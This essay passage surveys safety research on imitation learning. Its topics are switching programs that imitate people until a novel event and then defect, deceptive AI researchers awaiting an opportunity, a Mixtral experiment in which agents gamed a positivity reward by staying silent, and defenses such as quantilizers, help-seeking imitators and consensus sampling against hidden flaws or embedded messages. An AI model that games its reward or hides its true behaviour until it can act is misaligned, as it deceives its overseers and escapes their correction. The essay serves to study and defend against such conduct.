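An agent can therefore adopt the high-scoring policy with a KL divergence of at most Δ bits from the imitator. This limit does not depend on how trustworthy the people were or how long the agent keeps acting. The agent can imitate people until E happens, then use its whole KL allowance to switch policies. Cohen and colleagues assume that nearly perfect scores are a bad sign, since an agent might reach them by taking control of its own reward.

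More training data helps, because an event that has already happened can no longer serve as E. But the paper's second proposition shows that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses events of the form "time step T arrives". Some enormous numbers, such as 10^100, have very short descriptions, so there is always a simple event still to come. The proposition does not establish how soon it will come, and it may lie far beyond the life of any real system. Cohen and colleagues offer self-driving cars as a practical parallel, since they keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

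### The silent teacher

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model that was then close to the state of the art. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base version of Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A second model scored how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Base Mixtral was also the reference policy, which the agent had to stay fairly close to.

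The team found the usual penalty per token hard to tune, so they built a network that kept the agent within a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5, and silent exchanges used so few tokens that many fit into one conversation. The agents used most of their budget on the first few silences. Later silences used almost none of it, because Mixtral predicts that a simple pattern will continue. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. The 10-nat agents were only moderately successful at keeping the conversation silent.

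GPT-3.5-turbo judged the base model's teaching better than the 10-nat agents' in 85% of comparisons, and better than the 20-nat agents' in 89%. The team then retrained the agents on 512-token conversations with the same total budgets. The agents were silent about as often as before with 10 nats and more often with 20, although the budget per token had halved. Developers who track only the average divergence per token would miss this.

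Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student making remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the 10-nat agents were further from real teachers than from the model of them. The experiment did not test the claim that nearly perfect policies have short descriptions, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high score. The silence was also a harmless failure under a crude reward.

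### The effect on a quantilizer

Cohen and colleagues mention quantilization only as a related method, but combining their proof with Taylor's argument gives a bound on how likely a quantilizer is to produce a bad policy's outputs. If the imitator gives those outputs a total probability of 2^(−Δ), a q-quantilizer built on it can give them at most 2^(−Δ)/q, and it reaches that maximum if the proxy ranks them highest.

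| Δ | Imitator's risk | Limit at q = 0.1 | Limit at q = 0.01 | Limit at q = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1 in 1,024 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 20 bits | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 105,000 | 1 in 10,500 | 95% |
| 30 bits | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 in 107 million | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 1,070 |
| 40 bits | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 in 110 billion | 1 in 11 billion | 1 in 1.1 million |

With 30 bits of protection, a laboratory could select from the top hundredth of policies with little risk from this source, but selecting from the top billionth would make the bad policy almost certain. Selection compounds, so an agent that discards the worse half of its options at each of 30 steps can cancel the protection completely.

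A KL limit gives much less protection here, as it does against other rare harms. With the same 4.6 nats of KL divergence as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, a policy could raise the probability of the bad behaviour from one in 1.1 billion to about 25%.

Nobody knows Δ for a real model. Program lengths depend on the choice of programming language, no algorithm can find the shortest program in general, and a neural network is not an ideal Bayesian imitator. The theorem also gives only a lower bound on the imitator's risk, since many events and many bad policies can add to it. The theorem can therefore show that a very small q is unsafe, but not that a larger q is safe.

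The Mixtral experiment suggests a rough upper limit on Δ for one behaviour, silence. If an agent with a 20-nat budget was silent in every conversation, base Mixtral must have given silence a probability of at least e^(−20), or about one in 485 million, so Δ is at most 29 bits. A plan to take over a laboratory's computers would presumably take longer to describe than "say nothing".

Taken literally, the theorem may also require a large Δ. The program uses a number to decide when to stop searching, and that number depends on the probability of everything the imitator has observed. If that probability is around 2^(−10¹³), writing down the exponent could take more than 40 bits. This calculation provides only limited reassurance, because a cruder bad policy would not need the number.

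### Why research is exposed

Researchers try to produce new results, and many of these are simple events, such as the first proof of a famous conjecture or the first AI system to pass a well-known test. Training only on work from before 2023 keeps out most machine-written text, but it also means that every later AI system is new to the model.

Audits have the same gap. Three million clean papers on familiar subjects provide no evidence about behaviour that begins only after some future event. Auditors can write prompts in which such an event has already happened, but they can only test events they think of, and the model may respond differently to the real one.

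How the laboratory scores research also matters. A typical reinforcement-learning system receives its reward as a number, and "make this number large" is a very short objective. An AI judge with billions of parameters could take billions of bits to describe exactly, so a switching program that contained a full copy of the judge would have negligible weight. But a switching program could instead use the objective "report spectacular results, whether or not they are true", which is also short and might score nearly as well.

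Readers of the LessWrong post by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues disagreed about how widely the problem applies. One suggested that if a system can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, it can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Someone replied that people can judge success in more situations than their habits cover. A person can reward an AI for curing malaria even if the cure involves steps the person would never have taken. This seems right for much research, where the aim is familiar but the method has to be new.

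Another reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that fool an image classifier. The reader suggested penalising text that looks abnormal at any scale, from single tokens to a summary of the whole. A summary of the silent conversations would look strange to a person, but the reader acknowledged that someone would have to test whether a model also gives such summaries a low probability.

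### Imitating a deceptive researcher

A deceptive AI that poses as an honest researcher until it has an opportunity is a special case of the switching program. Its work before that point could match an honest person's exactly, so a long record of good work would not make the deceptive explanation less likely relative to the honest one.

Cohen and Hutter, who both worked on the theorem, think that imitation without optimization is fairly safe. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), they examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, and reject all of them. They argue mainly that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be imitating humans very poorly. Critics can answer that nobody has ever had the means to take such control, so the data do not show what people would do if they had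 the means.

One of the six arguments is that a model might come to predict the actions of a superintelligent AI in a story. Cohen and Hutter reply that human authors do not know how to take over the world, so a model imitating such an author would describe a takeover without producing a plan that works.

This reply is weaker for a model that can predict authors unlike those in its training data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* distinguishes an imitator, which would not be expected to outperform the people it copies, from a predictor, which might outperform everyone in its training data because it can predict that more capable people will exist. The same ability could let it predict an AI more capable than any human storyteller. Recent training text may also include the work of real AI systems, which are not characters invented by people.

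Another argument is that an imitator might mistakenly learn "achieve X in the best way" instead of "achieve X as a human would", because the first is often a simpler idea. Cohen and Hutter answer that a model has to account for its whole dataset, and that a program predicting human behaviour in most contexts and optimal behaviour in a few special ones would be oddly cumbersome.

That answer is compatible with the theorem. A cumbersome program has a weight of perhaps 2^(−Δ), so a single sample will almost never show its effects, while a strong optimizer will search for them. A quantilizer falls between the two, and q determines how close it is to each.

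These arguments favour imitation without selection wherever imitation is useful enough. A forum comment, *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, points out that a faithful simulation of a person could run faster as technology advances. The commenter thinks this would make it an effectively superhuman alignment researcher that people had good reason to trust.

Cohen and Hutter also discuss the danger that a goal-directed part of the network might imitate people during training only so that it could act differently later. They argue that this part would do nothing useful in training except approve the output of the part that does the imitating, so further training would tend to degrade the goal-directed part. If they are wrong, even a single unselected sample from the model could be dangerous.

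### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues recommend replacing the ordinary imitator with the pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible programs. A program belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all likelier programs, where α is a small number that the designer chooses. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any plausible program gives. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person what to do.

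Suppose one plausible program gives a routine experiment a probability of 0.9 and a riskier experiment 0.1, while a second gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The imitator picks the routine experiment 80% of the time and the riskier one 10% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 10%. Now suppose a new event makes a third plausible program switch to a different scheme. That program gives both experiments a probability of zero, and the first two give the scheme zero, so the imitator always asks for help.

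Let w be the starting weight of the program that matches the person's true behaviour. The probability that this program ever drops out of the plausible set is at most α/w. While it remains in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. This is the condition γ̂(a) ≤ Mγ(a) with M = 1, so Taylor's original limit of k/q applies again to a quantilizer that samples from the pessimistic imitator, even in new situations.

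To keep that limit, the designer has to count requests for help as possible outcomes. Suppose the imitator finishes a proposal unaided only 0.3% of the time, and q is 0.01. The quantilizer should then return one of those proposals 30% of the time and ask for help the other 70%. If the designer discarded the requests for help and selected from the best 1% of the finished proposals, the density ratio could reach about 33,000.

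An imitator is almost certain to ask for help at some point in a long document. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of asking at each token, it would finish a 10,000-token paper unaided about once in 22,000 attempts.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tried a small version, in which the imitator learned to choose restaurants for three demanding clients of a travel agency. It started with about half a million possible policies. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps. It needed help with about 4% of the recommendations clients required, and no client left.

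Their general theorems are much weaker than this result suggests. One limits the expected sum, over all time, of the cubed probability of asking for help. In the restaurant example, that limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if the half-million policies start with equal weights. The theorem therefore proves that requests eventually become rare, but not that they do so within any useful time.

Another theorem shows that an event stays unlikely under the imitator if it would have been sufficiently unlikely with the person in charge. With the same settings, "sufficiently unlikely" means a probability below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁶), even for a single step.

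The method also requires the person's true behaviour to match one of the candidate programs, and the designer must choose α without knowing w. Nobody has found an efficient way to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models trained for the same task might approximate the plausible set. They hesitate to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility.

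In research, the imitator would ask for help most often when its plausible programs disagree, which tends to happen in new situations. People would therefore do much of the novel work themselves and leave the routine parts to the AI. But their answers would be direct evidence of how people act after the event, and would count against any program that had switched.

### Sampling only where models agree

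A laboratory could also compare several complete models. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least s of the models are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a model at random and draw an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each model gives to that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all of them.
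4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, return nothing.

Suppose a laboratory has three models and assumes that two are safe. If an ordinary paper's probabilities under the three models are in the ratio 4:5:6, the algorithm accepts it 90% of the time. If one model has planted a hidden flaw in a paper, the ratio might be 1:1:10,000, and the algorithm would accept it about 0.03% of the time. The algorithm can reject the paper without anyone finding the flaw, which matters because some hidden messages and software vulnerabilities are provably undetectable by inspection.

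The risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. There are at most R rounds, and in each round the chance of returning a given output is the average of its s lowest probabilities across the models. That average cannot exceed the output's average probability under any s models, including the s safest.

The algorithm's chance of returning an output depends on how much the safe models overlap. For two models, the overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. If the two safe models in the example overlap by 0.2, the chance of getting nothing after R rounds is at most 0.9^R, which falls below 5% at 29 rounds. With 29 rounds and an average risk of one in a million across the safe models, the limit on risk after selecting the top hundredth is 0.29%.

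The output distributions of two models overlap far less for long texts than for short ones. Suppose two models write papers that each require 10,000 independent choices between two words. One model gives the words equal probability, and the other prefers the first word by 55% to 45%. The overlap is less than one in 250,000, although most readers would never notice the difference. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir call small overlap between harmless language models a crucial limitation.

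Their image experiment avoided this difficulty. Two of the three sources were the same image model, Janus-Pro-7B, and the third used that model to hide a credit card number in each picture. Across 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned a picture with a hidden number, and by R = 4 it returned a picture for every prompt. With so few prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12%.

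Consensus also does not help when all the models share an error. Models trained on similar human text could all give some probability to the same switching program, and the guarantee depends on the average risk of the safest models. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir acknowledge a similar weakness with universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat the safety training of many models at once.

The method's caution would also hurt research in another way. If only one model proposes a brilliant idea, the others give it a low probability and the algorithm will probably reject it. The team accepts this loss because the model that proposes the idea could also be the malicious one.

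A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), describes a variant that abstains less often. When every round ends in rejection, it returns one of the rejected candidates with probability one half. That would keep a system running, but in a new situation a laboratory might prefer no answer to one that failed the test for agreement.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir expect much more overlap when answers are short and tightly specified, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. A laboratory could therefore use consensus to choose the next experiment from a list of ten, even if consensus would not work for writing the paper. Someone would still have to write the list, and if people wrote it, the models could choose only from experiments that people had thought of.
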